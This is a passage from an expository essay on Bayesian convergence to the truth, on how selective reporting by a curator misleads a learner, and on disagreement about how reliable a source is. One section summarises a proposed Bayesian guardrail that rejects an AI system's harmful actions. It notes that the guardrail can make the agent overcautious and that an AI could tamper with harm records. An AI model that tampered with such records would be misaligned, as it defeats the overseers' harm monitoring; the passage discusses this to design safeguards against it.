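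Schwartz's theorem does not apply, because the prior includes no hypothesis whose KL divergence from the truth is below 0.29. Q has a divergence of 0.29, and every Hₘ has an infinite divergence because it gives probability zero to reports that do occur. The result is also consistent with Doob's theorem, because the prior gives the truth probability zero, and the learner would recognise Q or any Hₘ if it were true.

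The learner would converge on the truth if the same hypotheses had different prior weights. If Hₘ has prior probability 1/2^(m+1), the weight on the surviving Hₘ shrinks far more slowly than the weight on Q, so her posterior moves to ever larger values of m and therefore towards the truth. The KL condition still fails with this prior.

### How common such failures are

In 1963, Freedman gave the original example, using a prior he had built to fail. The data came from a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, and the learner became certain that the parameter was 3/4. Diaconis and Freedman report that Bayesians usually respond that "nobody would ever use a prior like that".

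In 1965 Freedman showed that, in a topological sense, a learner typically fails to settle on the truth when the data have infinitely many possible outcomes. A set is nowhere dense if every region contains a smaller region that doesn't overlap it. A countable union of such sets is called meagre, and a property is typical if the exceptions form a meagre set. Freedman proved that the learner succeeds only for a meagre set of pairs of a prior and a truth. For a typical pair, her expected posterior probability for any given region of hypotheses, however far from the truth, comes arbitrarily close to 1 again and again.

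Kleijn thinks the only justified conclusion is that Doob's theorem lacks a condition on the prior, which Schwartz had already supplied. One good prior is built by breaking a stick of length 1 at a random point. The length of the broken piece is the probability of the first outcome, a random piece of the remainder gives the probability of the second, and so on. Freedman proved that a learner with this prior finds the truth, whatever it is. This holds even if she chooses her opinions about the first thousand outcomes freely and uses stick-breaking only for the rest.

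But mixing such a prior with a single extra hypothesis can be enough to spoil it, as Freedman and Diaconis (1983) showed in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*. *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (2026) describes a related example from 1992. A learner gives probability one half to a particular continuous curve, H, and the other half to "something else", for which she uses a Dirichlet prior centred on H. This is a standard prior for distributions of unknown shape, but every distribution it generates is concentrated on a countable list of values, so exact repeats should be common. In its simplest version, if the data have not repeated so far, the i-th observation is new with probability only 1/i, whereas under H every observation is new. Both alternatives give new values the same distribution, so where the data fall doesn't affect the odds. After ten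 different values, the odds on H have risen by a factor of 3.6 million, whichever continuous curve produced them. The 2026 paper argues that priors need not be contrived to fail, and this one looks like something a statistician might choose.

The 1986 example of Diaconis and Freedman also uses a prior that a statistician had seriously proposed. The learner is estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution. She has a normal prior for the centre and a symmetrised Dirichlet prior for the shape, built around the Cauchy curve, a bell shape with heavy tails. For some true distributions, she ends up reasoning almost as if she were certain that the errors follow the Cauchy curve.

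For example, suppose the true centre is 0 and each observation is +2 or −2 with equal probability, but the learner assumes a Cauchy curve. The centres that best fit such data are then +1.73 and −1.73. Each observation multiplies the odds on either of them against the true centre by 1.25 on average. Each +2 also multiplies the odds on +1.73 against −1.73 by about 14, and each −2 divides them by the same factor. Her estimate therefore swings between the two for ever. Diaconis and Freedman smoothed the two points into a density with three peaks, the tallest at the true centre, and the estimate still swings. The average of the data would converge to the true centre, and so would the learner's estimate if the true density had a single peak.

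In a comment printed with Diaconis and Freedman's paper, Andrew Barron traced the trouble to the Dirichlet prior's total likelihood, which is exponentially too small. Schwartz's KL condition rules this out. Diaconis and Freedman concluded that in high-dimensional problems "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". Later work supports their caution. In *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2014) found that intuitive priors did badly in several problems that simple non-Bayesian estimators handle well.

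### Consistency as agreement with everyone

Diaconis and Freedman also gave Bayesians who do not believe in true distributions a reason to care about consistency. They linked consistency to weak merging by showing that a prior is consistent at every possible truth if and only if a learner with any other prior is certain that the two priors' predictions about the near future will come to agree.

Suppose Ann's prior is consistent everywhere, and let Bob have any other prior. Bob believes that the data come from some distribution in his prior's range. By Doob's theorem, he is certain that he will learn that distribution. Ann will learn it too because her prior is consistent, so Bob is certain that their forecasts will converge. Conversely, suppose everyone is certain of coming to agree with Ann. This includes someone who is sure of one particular distribution. If the data come from that distribution,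 Ann's forecasts must approach his, which can happen only if her posterior concentrates on it. The same argument applies to every distribution, so Ann's prior is consistent everywhere.

The learner who came to believe in Q fails this test. Someone who is sure that the coin is fair and the curator honest will always expect a 1 half of the time, while she expects it three-quarters of the time. Diaconis and Freedman suggest catching such priors in advance by inventing possible streams, working out the posterior each would produce, and changing the prior if the result is absurd. She could have found the problem with her prior by imagining a single stream in which half the reports are 1.

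### Belot's charge of arrogance

By Doob's theorem, a Bayesian learner is certain that her beliefs will settle on the truth. Belot considers this certainty a defect. In his main example, a learner sees the digits of an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one at a time, and has to judge whether the whole sequence is periodic. No finite beginning can settle this. Belot calls her prior open-minded if, whatever she has seen, some continuation would raise her probability for "periodic" to at least one half and another would lower it below one half. For example, a prior is open-minded if it gives half its weight to fair coin flips and divides the other half suitably among all the periodic sequences.

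Anyone who chooses the digits can prevent such a learner from ever settling. They can show her a repeating pattern until she thinks the sequence is at least as likely to be periodic as not, then irregular digits until she thinks this is unlikely, then a longer repeating pattern, and so on forever. They can force another change of mind after any initial digits, so the sequences that change her mind infinitely often are topologically typical, even though she assigns the set of these sequences probability zero.

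Belot objects that Bayesians are "forbidden to think that there is any chance that they will be fooled". He does not blame a Bayesian learner for failing, since every open-minded method, Bayesian or not, fails on typical sequences.

Belot argues that the troublesome sequences can't be dismissed as sceptical fantasies, like the idea that life is a dream, because in this problem observation eventually refutes every false hypothesis about the sequence. There is also a reason not to forbid open-minded priors: someone who watches a possibly chaotic moon of Saturn may have good reason never to close the question of whether its motion is periodic.

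Other philosophers have proposed changes to the theory:

- Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that the worry largely disappears if we consider large but finite numbers of observations.
- Brian Weatherson replaces the learner's single prior with imprecise probabilities.
- Adam Elga, and Nielsen and Stewart after him, drop countable additivity, which lets a learner admit that she may fail. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) objects that these modest learners can become certain of a falsehood.

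In *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, Nielsen and Stewart also defend Belot against a popular misreading that gives his argument stronger premises than it needs. In 1984, Brian Skyrms defended the learner's certainty that her beliefs will converge to the truth. He wrote that she should not worry about a set of probability zero, because the probabilities are her own degrees of belief.

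*Pride and Probability* (Zaffora Blando, 2024) examines which questions cause the problem. For several natural classes of questions whose answers depend nearly continuously on the data, success is typical in the topological sense as well. But every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which failure is typical in that sense.

How much the objection matters depends on where the data come from. The sequences in which half of the digits are 1 in the long run form a meagre set, so a fair coin has probability zero of producing a topologically typical sequence. Topological typicality therefore seems a poor guide to what a learner should worry about when the data come from a chance process. But a curator who picks the digits and knows the learner's prior can use Belot's construction to make the learner fail.

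### What failure requires when the prior has KL support

For measurements on a continuous scale, KL support alone ensures that the learner eventually gets the probability of any given interval right. Her density may still be far from the true one in total variation, because that distance also counts events made up of many arbitrarily small intervals.

Barron constructed such a case in 1988, the only one known according to *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (Bariletto and Walker, 2025). The true density is uniform between 0 and 1. The prior puts half its probability on smooth curves that include the uniform one, and half on "combs", which divide the range into many tiny equal pieces and have height 2 on half of them and 0 on the rest. Every comb is at total variation distance 1/2 from the truth.

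A comb whose teeth cover all n observations has 2ⁿ times the likelihood of the true density. Only about one fine comb in 2ⁿ covers them all, so the two factors cancel, and the total likelihood of the combs shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. The smooth curves close to the uniform one have so little prior probability that their total likelihood drops below a multiple of e^(−2√n) infinitely often. For n = 100, 1/n is 0.01 and e^(−2√n) is about two billionths. The learner therefore repeatedly becomes nearly certain that the true density is a comb.

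Bariletto and Walker prove that, in a broad class of models with KL support, the posterior can fail to settle on the truth only if it keeps returning to hypotheses whose likelihood exceeds that of the truth by a factor of about e^(γn), for some γ > 0, and whose prior probability is about e^(−γn). The modeller would have to know the truth already to arrange such a match. Barron's prior, for instance, fails only if the truth is exactly uniform. The proof covers only models in which the average log-likelihood advantage over the truth stays bounded, which excludes some models that statisticians use.

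Bariletto and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for models with finitely many parameters. Given KL support, a learner can miss the true parameter only if parameters far from it can produce nearly the same distribution. In their example, the density on the interval from 0 to 1 is proportional to 1 + cos(θx). The density is uniform at θ = 0, but a very large θ produces ripples so fine that every interval has nearly the same probability as under the uniform density. If the true θ is above 0, the learner finds it from any prior with full support. If it is 0, she could fail in principle, but very mild limits on the prior for large θ prevent this. Models with infinitely many parameters need separate treatment because they can closely match almost any distribution in this way.

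The 2025 results are consistent with the warnings in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*. The Dirichlet mixture, Freedman's priors and the prior of the learner who believed in Q all lack KL support at the truth. When the data are independent, KL support is the condition most worth checking.

### What the theorems assume about the curator

The modeller doesn't know the truth, so he cannot choose a prior to match it, but a curator who knows the prior may be able to choose a distribution at which that prior fails. In the example with Q, she can mislead the learner just by flipping a fair coin and reporting the results honestly.

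Most curators can do harm more easily, because both Doob and Schwartz assume that the stream consists of independent draws from the distribution the learner wants to know. Kleijn extends the theory to dependent data, but the learner's hypotheses must still describe how the stream arises. The curator who discards half of the tails from a coin of bias 0.6 sends independent draws with a 75% chance of heads. A learner with a uniform prior meets both of Schwartz's conditions for that distribution, so the theorem guarantees that her estimate of the coin's bias converges to 0.75 instead of 0.6.

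A curator who reports every flip of the same coin but sends each head twice also produces a stream that is 75% heads. These reports are not independent, so Schwartz's theorem no longer applies. A learner who treats the reports as separate flips will still settle on 0.75, because her estimate follows the share of heads in the stream.

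## When choosing what the learner sees does no harm

A curator can choose much of what a learner sees without misleading her, as long as the curator chooses before seeing the outcomes. Lecture slides from the University of Helsinki illustrate this with ten rolls of a die that all came up six. Someone may have rolled the die just ten times, kept rolling until she had ten sixes and needed only ten rolls, or rolled it 60 times and reported only the sixes.

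Suppose the learner sees ten sixes and compares a fair die with a loaded one that lands six half the time. If the die was rolled only ten times, the data favour the loaded die by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, to one. A plan to stop after ten sixes doesn't change this figure. But if the die was rolled 60 times, the other 50 rolls were not sixes, and the data favour the fair die by about two million to one.

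### Which choices cancel out

Consider a curator who has several coins and decides after each flip which coin to flip next, or whether to stop. For any hypothesis about the coins, each step contributes two factors to the probability of what happens:

P(choice | reports so far) × P(outcome | choice, reports so far, hypothesis)

The first factor is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. The learner can therefore leave the curator out of her likelihood, even if the curator is hostile and knows her prior.

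The factor doesn't cancel if the curator flips a coin and looks at the result before deciding whether to report it, because the probability that she stays silent then depends on the coin's bias. If she flips one coin more often because she privately knows that it is biased, the number of flips is also evidence. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, note that a stopping rule may have unknown settings as long as the learner's prior treats them as independent of the hypotheses.

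### Rubin's two conditions

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, gave the general version. He treated whatever the learner doesn't see as missing data, and stated two conditions under which a Bayesian can ignore the process that hides it:

- **The data are missing at random.** Given what the learner sees, the gaps in the data are equally probable whatever the missing values are.
- **The parameters are distinct.** For a Bayesian, this means that the learner's prior treats the unknown features of the selection process as independent of what she wants to learn.

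Selection that meets both conditions is ignorable. Suppose a curator flips a coin twice and the learner sees a head followed by a gap. If the rule was to show the second flip only when the first was tails, the learner can't infer anything about the second flip from the gap. The likelihood of a bias θ toward heads is then θ, and a learner with a uniform prior estimates the bias as 2/3. If the rule was to show the second flip only when it was heads, the hidden flip must be tails. The likelihood is then θ(1 − θ), and her estimate is 1/2.

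Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, give a short proof of the Bayesian result. The full likelihood is a sum over all possible values of the missing data. Each term is the probability of the complete data multiplied by the probability of the gaps. If the data are missing at random, the probability of the gaps is the same in every term, so it can be moved outside the sum. The sum is then the likelihood of the visible data. If the parameters are also distinct, the factor outside the sum carries no information about what the learner wants to know.

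The first condition concerns only the gaps that actually occurred. Suppose a curator always hides tails, and the learner knows there were five coin flips. If all five land heads, nothing is missing and the learner can ignore the filter. Seaman and colleagues describe a published disagreement over a similar case. Heitjan said the data were missing at random, but Diggle disagreed because he was using a stricter definition that covers every gap that might have occurred.

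They also point out that ignorability, in Rubin's sense, is a property of the selection process the learner assumes, whether or not that assumption is true. A learner who trusts a dishonest curator will calculate as if the selection were ignorable, and she won't be able to detect the error from the calculation.

*Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) still relies on Rubin's conditions. When selection depends on unobserved values, the learner has to model the selection explicitly and average over all the unobserved quantities that influenced it.

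### Stopping at a convenient moment

Optional stopping means using the results so far to decide whether to collect more data. The coin flips after the stop are missing, but the decision to stop depends only on flips the learner has seen, so the data are missing at random.

Choosing what the learner sees can do harm in classical significance testing. A curator who tests a fair coin for bias at the 5% level after every flip will eventually get a significant result with probability one. But Hendriksen and colleagues prove that the posterior odds are the same whether the curator planned the number of flips or stopped whenever they liked. The flips determine whether the stopping rule is met, so knowing that the curator stopped adds no information.

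Suppose the curator flips a fair coin until heads outnumber tails, and the learner starts with even odds that the coin's probability of heads is 0.6 rather than 0.5. If the first flip is a head, the odds on 0.6 rise to 1.2. If heads first outnumber tails after 101 flips, the odds are only 0.16, because 51 heads in 101 flips are good evidence for a fair coin. Averaged over all possible stopping points, the odds are exactly 1, their starting value.

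Someone can still go wrong by averaging the share of heads over many of these streams. Every stream ends with heads ahead, so the average is about 79%. A learner who knows that all the streams come from one coin would pool the flips instead, and the pooled share of heads tends to 50%.

The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder tested another sense in which Bayesian methods handle optional stopping. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, describe his simulation of 40,000 experiments. Half of them drew measurements with a mean of zero, and the other half drew the mean itself from a bell curve. Each experiment stopped when the odds reached ten to one either way, or after 25 measurements. Among experiments that ended at odds of about 3.5 to one, the favoured hypothesis had produced about 3.5 times as many as the other. The ratio matched the odds at other values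 too, because every sequence of measurements that ends at odds of c to one is c times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, and so is the whole collection of such sequences.

### How far a curator can push the odds

A curator who wants the learner to believe something false can still wait until the data happen to support it, then stop. The martingale in the proof of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem puts an upper limit on her chance of success.

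Let R be the odds on a false hypothesis against the true one, divided by their prior value. R starts at 1. Like the likelihood ratio in that proof, it is a fair game if the true hypothesis holds, because the factors that multiply it average 1. If R had more than a 1/k chance of ever reaching k, a gambler could start with one unit, stop on reaching k and expect to leave with more than k × 1/k = 1 unit. That is impossible in a fair game where the gambler can never go into debt. The odds on a false hypothesis therefore have at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times their prior value. This is a case of an inequality Jean Ville published in 1939.

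For example, a curator might flip a fair coin until the odds that its bias is 0.6 have risen from 1:1 to 20:1. Her chance of ever succeeding is between 4.2% and 5%. It can be below 5% because the last head may take the odds slightly past 20:1.

The bound also holds when the curator chooses which coin to flip next. Even if she knows the true biases, each factor averages 1 as long as she hasn't seen the outcome. A learner who ignores such a curator's choices may miss some evidence, but the bound still holds for that learner.

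This protection disappears if the curator sees the outcomes of finished experiments before choosing which ones to release. With 100 fair coins, she can expect four or five to reach 20 to one, and she could send the learner only those.

### Priors that weaken the protection

The bound applies when a false hypothesis is compared with the exact distribution that produces the data, but a learner's hypothesis is often vaguer. Suppose she compares "fair" with "biased" and spreads her prior for "biased" evenly between 0 and 1, but every biased coin she meets has a bias of 0.55. If the coins' biases really were spread evenly, a curator could raise the odds on "fair" from 1:1 to 10:1 for at most 10% of the biased coins. When they all have a bias of 0.55, the curator succeeds more than 15% of the time.

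De Heide and Grünwald argue that this is usual in practice, because most Bayesians choose priors for convenience and would not bet on them. They accept that optional stopping is no problem for someone whose prior adequately represents her beliefs.

Some standard priors also depend on the planned sample size. *Safe Testing* (2019) explains that if the curator stops early, neither the prior for the original plan nor the prior for the actual number of observations is correct. This problem affects some default methods for comparing two proportions.

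Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, in *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996), asked whether a Bayesian could design an experiment that is certain to raise her probability for some hypothesis. She can't if her probabilities are countably additive, because her possible posteriors, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is, average to her prior and so can't all be above it. They showed that this argument can fail when probabilities are only finitely additive.

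In a standard puzzle about two positive whole numbers, A and B, the learner thinks every value is equally likely for each, so any particular value has probability zero. If the curator reveals A, the learner becomes certain that B is larger, because only finitely many numbers are no larger than A. If the curator reveals B instead, the learner becomes certain that A is larger. The curator can therefore pick the learner's conclusion without looking at either number. Goldstein (2001) examines a paradox of this kind in *Avoiding foregone conclusions*.

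A flat prior over an unbounded range causes a related problem. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) uses Ville's inequality to let experimenters check their results after every observation, but warns that this requires a proper prior, whose probabilities sum to one. With this flat prior, the ratio that the inequality limits is undefined.

### A guarantee for data that are not independent

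Harmless questions can also be useless, since uninformative data don't change the learner's odds. A curator can even wait for a misleading run of flips and then switch to irrelevant coins, so that the learner never recovers.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, prove a guarantee that allows for such curators. They consider a countable list of theories, each of which gives probabilities for whole streams, and assume that the true theory has a positive prior. With probability at least 1 − d, the posterior on the true theory never falls below d times its prior. If the prior is 0.1 and d is 0.05, the posterior has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.005.

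The proof applies Ville's inequality to 1 divided by the posterior on the true theory. This quantity equals 1 plus the odds against that theory, so it does not rise on average. It starts at 1/prior, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/(d × prior) is at most d.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner will find the truth. In an example from the paper, the first observation is a 1 with probability d under the true theory and with certainty under its only rival. Every later observation is a fair coin flip under both. So with probability d, the first observation is a 1 and multiplies the odds on the truth by d, and no later observation changes those odds.

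Bengio and colleagues want to use the result as a guardrail for an AI system that proposes actions. Each theory gives some probability that an action will cause harm. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and shortlists each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the sum of its own posterior and those of all theories ranked above it. If α is less than d times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays on the shortlist at all times with probability at least 1 − d. While it is on the shortlist, the highest harm probability given by any shortlisted theory is an upper bound on the real one, and the guardrail rejects any action for which this bound is too high.

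The drawback is that guardrails can make the agent too cautious. The researchers tested them in a simple game with ten actions, where an episode ends in an explosion if the reward goes above a threshold. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions, and the agent often died. The developer also doesn't know the true theory's prior, so she has to guess how small α needs to be.

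The guarantee depends on what counts as the true theory. In the paper's account of an agent acting in the world, a theory includes the policy used to collect the observations. If a curator withholds some outcomes, the true theory must describe the withholding as well as the coin. A learner whose theories all assume complete reporting gives the true theory a prior of zero, so the guarantee does not apply to her.

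A false theory can also match the data perfectly. Suppose one theory correctly describes when harm occurs, and another describes when harm is *recorded*. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories predict the same data and their relative odds stay the same. If the recording process fails, the data start to favour the theory about records. The shortlist can help because, with high probability, it contains both theories until the first failure. An AI system could then avoid tampering with the records if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

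### What hidden filtering does

A curator who secretly withholds half of the tails makes a coin of bias 0.6 look like one of bias 0.75. If she does the same with a fair coin, two-thirds of the flips the learner sees are heads, and a naive learner who considers every bias between 0 and 1 converges on 2/3.

Ville's bound no longer holds. When the learner compares a bias of 0.6 with the true bias of 0.5, each head multiplies the odds on 0.6 by 1.2 and each tail multiplies them by 0.8. These factors average 1 with honest reports but 1.07 in the filtered stream, where their logarithms average more than zero. The odds on 0.6 therefore reach 20 to 1 with probability 1, whereas an honest curator had at most a 5% chance of producing those odds.

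The learner ends at 2/3 because that bias fits the stream best. If she considers a bias q, the average log-likelihood per report is

(2/3) ln q + (1/3) ln(1 − q),

which is highest at q = 2/3. The true bias of 1/2 loses 0.057 per report by comparison. After 200 reports, the evidence for 2/3 over 1/2 is typically about 83,000 to one.

The same rule covers misspecified learners in general, meaning those whose hypotheses do not include the process that produces the stream. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proved that under certain conditions the posterior becomes confined to a particular set of hypotheses. For independent reports, these are the ones with the smallest KL divergence from the distribution of the stream. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to models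 with infinitely many parameters.

Different curators can therefore lead a naive learner to different limits. If the coin is fair and the curator withholds a share w of the tails, the limit is 1/(2 − w). It rises from 1/2 when she withholds nothing to 1 when she withholds every tail.

The learner's beliefs may also never converge, because several hypotheses can be equally close to the reported data. Suppose a learner is sure that a coin's bias is either 0.4 or 0.6. The true bias is 0.6, but the curator withholds a third of the heads, so half of the reports are heads. Both hypotheses are then equally far from the reported data. The learner's log-odds follow a random walk, and she becomes almost certain of each hypothesis in turn, infinitely often. Bengio and colleagues give the same example with an honestly reported fair coin.

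This can't happen to a learner who considers every bias, since only one of them matches the share of heads. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, showed that it also can't happen in a broad class of standard models, which includes coin flips. For richer models, De Blasi and Walker (2012), in *Bayesian asymptotics with misspecified models*, found a condition on the prior that makes the posterior concentrate around the nearest hypotheses, if any exist. This condition is stricter than the one for a learner whose hypotheses include the truth, but De Blasi and Walker recommend meeting it anyway, because in practice nobody knows whether the truth is among them.

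If the learner's model is misspecified, choices that would otherwise be harmless can mislead her. Suppose she believes that two coins have the same bias, but one has a bias of 0.4 and the other 0.6. A curator who reports every flip honestly can lead her to any estimate between 0.4 and 0.6 by choosing how often to flip each coin. If a coin's bias drifts and she assumes that it is constant, her estimate also depends on when the curator stops.

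### Filters in published research

Scientific publishing filters results in much the same way. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) studies z-scores from the abstracts of research papers. A z-score is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, and results beyond ±1.96 usually count as statistically significant. Few of the z-scores lie between −1.96 and 1.96, which suggests that authors and journals leave out many results that are not significant. To learn from the reported results, the paper has to assume that within a certain range every result has the same chance of appearing.

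Most filters leave less obvious traces. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) gives an example in which true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, and researchers report each result with a probability equal to their posterior probability that the true effect is not negative. They report half of all results, and the published record looks exactly as it would if they reported everything and no true effect were negative. Similarly, the filtered fair coin produces the same stream as an unfiltered coin with a bias of 2/3.

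### What the learner gains from knowing how much is missing

A learner who knows that the curator withholds half the tails can correct for it. If the coin lands heads with probability θ, heads make up 2θ/(1 + θ) of the stream, which equals 2/3 only if θ is 1/2.

She also doesn't need to know the rate if she knows how many flips the curator withheld. Suppose she sees 500 heads and 250 tails and knows that 250 flips are missing. If she also knows that the curator drops only tails, she can infer that there were 500 heads in 1,000 flips, and her estimate is again 1/2.

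Survey researchers can often count the responses they are missing. UBC's *Data collection mechanisms*, a set of course notes, compares biased data collection with a door-to-door survey in which some people refuse to answer. The two have the same mathematical structure, except that the surveyor can count the refusals. Astronomers often can't count the objects they miss, which KIPAC's *Notes* on selection effects calls truncation. If the learner knows that only tails may be missing but not how many, a stream of coin flips that is two-thirds heads is consistent with any probability of heads above 0 and up to 2/3.

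Knowing the number helps less if the missing flips could be either heads or tails. The 1,000 flips then contain between 500 and 750 heads, so the bias could be anywhere from 1/2 to 3/4. If the curator withheld flips regardless of how they landed, the selection is ignorable and the answer is 2/3, but the learner can't tell from the reports whether she did. Where the learner's conclusion falls within the interval depends on the learner's prior beliefs about the curator. More flips from the same curator locate the ends of the interval more precisely but don't bring the ends closer together.

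## When the learner does not know how reliable its source is

When two learners don't know how often their source is right, they can see the same stream, agree about everything it will contain, and still disagree about the fact it is supposed to report. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) worked out how far apart the beliefs of such learners can end up.

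### The limit of an endless stream

In the simplest version of their model, the world is in one of two unobservable states, A or B. A source sends an endless stream of signals, each *a* or *b*. Each signal matches the state with a fixed probability, called the source's reliability. The standard theory assumes that the learner knows this probability, but here she has a prior over it, with density f_A if the state is A and f_B if it is B. A density describes how concentrated her probability is around each value.

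Suppose a share ρ of the first n signals are *a*. If the state is A and the reliability is p, the probability of this stream is

p^(ρn) × (1 − p)^((1−ρ)n).

The learner averages this over p, weighted by f_A. When n is large, the expression has a tall, narrow peak at p = ρ, so the average is roughly f_A(ρ) times the area under the peak. If the state is B, every *a* is an error. The peak then lies at p = 1 − ρ, and the average is roughly f_B(1 − ρ) times the same area. The area cancels in Bayes' rule. If the learner's prior probability for A is π, her posterior therefore tends to

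π f_A(ρ) / [π f_A(ρ) + (1 − π) f_B(1 − ρ)].

The posterior does not depend on the number of signals, because more signals only determine ρ more precisely. The posterior reaches 1 only if f_B(1 − ρ) is zero, which means that the learner had ruled out a source that is wrong a share ρ of the time.

For example, suppose two learners start at 50% on A, and 80% of the signals are *a* in the long run. The first gives 95% probability to the source being right more often than wrong, and spreads her probability evenly on each side of one half. Her density is 1.9 above one half and 0.1 below it, so her posterior on A tends to 1.9/(1.9 + 0.1) = 0.95. The second gives 60% to the source being right more often than wrong and spreads her probability the same way. Her densities are 1.2 and 0.8, so her posterior tends to 0.60.

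The learners' beliefs approach their limits quickly. After ten signals, eight of them *a*, the first learner's belief is 0.92. After 50 signals, 40 of them *a*, it is 0.95 to four decimal places, and a million more in the same proportion won't change that. The limit would be the same if 60% or 99% of the signals were *a*, because both densities are flat on each side of one half.

This is compatible with the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. Both learners come to expect 80% of future signals to be *a*, so their forecasts merge. But they agreed about the state at the start, and the shared data have moved them 0.35 apart. A third learner, who gives only a 30% probability to the source being mostly right, would move in the opposite direction and end at 0.30. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) proved in an earlier version of the work, *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, that if two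 learners' likelihood ratios differ by at least a fixed amount at every possible ρ, there are priors from which their disagreement is certain to grow.

They also proved that learners don't need to know the source's exact reliability. If both are certain that the source is right more than half the time, each expects to learn the state and to agree with the other, even if one thinks the source is right 60% of the time and the other thinks 90%. The first learner above is only 95% certain that the source is right more than half the time, and that small doubt is enough to stop her belief at 0.95.

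But removing the last 5% by assumption has a drawback. A learner who is certain that the reliability is 0.8 will go on believing it even if 99% of the signals are *a*, and put the excess down to luck. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence, but if the inspectors found residue everywhere in the country, they would start to suspect their instruments. The 2006 paper adds that other people may be trying to manipulate the learner's beliefs, a reason for doubt that matters more here.

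### Agreement can fail when doubt is tiny

Even a very small doubt about the source can cause a disagreement between two learners that does not shrink along with the doubt. As a single learner's doubt shrinks to nothing, her probability of eventually becoming almost certain of the true state goes to 1. But Acemoglu and colleagues proved that, for any two learners who are each certain how often every signal occurs in each state, one can always add doubt in such a way that, even as the doubt vanishes, both become nearly certain that their beliefs will end at least some fixed distance apart.

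Suppose the first learner initially gives A a probability of 2/3 and the second gives it 1/3. The first is 99.9% sure that the source's reliability is between 0.7975 and 0.8025, and the second is 99.9% sure that it is between 0.8075 and 0.8125. Each spreads the remaining 0.1% evenly from 0 to 1. If 80% of the signals are *a* in the long run, the first learner becomes almost certain of A. The second learner's range doesn't include 80%, so with enough data she has to abandon it and rely on the remaining 0.1%. That part of her belief treats a source that is right 80% of the time and one that is wrong 80% of the time as equally likely, so she learns nothing about the state from the signals and her probability of A returns to 1/3. Before any signals arrive, each learner is about 99.9% sure that she will learn the state and that the other won't.

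This result appears only after a lot of data. After 10,000 signals, the second learner is more than 99.9% sure of A, because her band still fits the stream well enough. After 100,000, she is back at 1/3. This is consistent with another of their theorems: if the standard model would lead two learners to agree, then learners with sufficiently small doubts will probably stay close for any chosen length of time before they separate. They separate sooner if the frequencies they expect are further apart. In one example the economists plot, the expected disagreement starts to rise steeply after only about 30 signals.

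### The condition on the tails

The second learner goes wrong because of how she spreads her remaining doubt about the source's reliability. If she had thought her estimate of it was much more likely to be slightly off than far off, she would still have taken a share of 80% as a sign of state A, with a source slightly less reliable than she expected.

The exact condition concerns the tails of the learners' beliefs about reliability. Suppose learner 1 expects a reliability of p₁ and learner 2 expects p₂, where the two values differ and both are above one half. Each thinks that the true reliability is her expected value plus η/m. Here η is random noise with a density f that is positive everywhere, symmetric around zero and steadily falling in the tails, and m grows as the doubt shrinks. If the state is A, learner 1 expects a share p₁ of the signals to be *a*. That share is |p₁ − p₂| away from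 what learner 2 expects in state A, and p₁ + p₂ − 1 away from what she expects in state B. Her likelihood ratio for B against A at that share is therefore

f(m(p₁ + p₂ − 1)) / f(m|p₁ − p₂|).

Agreement survives vanishing doubt if this ratio goes to zero as m grows, and fails if it tends to a positive number. The outcome depends on the type of tail:

- If f has rapidly varying tails, f(mx)/f(m) goes to zero for every x above 1. The normal and exponential curves are examples. The ratio goes to zero, and the learners agree in the limit.
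- If f has regularly varying tails, f(mx)/f(m) tends to x^(−α) for some α > 0. The tails then fall like a power of the distance, as in the Pareto and t-distributions. The ratio tends to [(p₁ + p₂ − 1)/|p₁ − p₂|]^(−α), which is positive, and both learners are nearly certain of a lasting disagreement.

Suppose the learners expect reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 and start at even odds. The two distances are then 0.5 and 0.3. With normal tails, the ratio is about 0.0003 at m = 10 and about 10⁻¹⁴ at m = 20. With the heavy-tailed Cauchy curve, for which α is 2, the ratio settles at (5/3)⁻² = 0.36. When the first learner is certain of A, the second learner's probability for A stays at about 0.74, however small the doubt was. If they expect reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.85, that probability reaches 0.97.

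Heavy tails arise naturally, since a learner who assumes a normal curve but is unsure of its width ends up with a t-distribution. Still, the disagreement in this example is modest when the learners' expectations are close, and the theorem shows only that *some* form of vanishing doubt breaks agreement. For learners of real sources, the ordinary doubt in the first example, 95% against 60%, seems the more serious problem because it takes effect within a few dozen signals.

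### Two explanations for every stream

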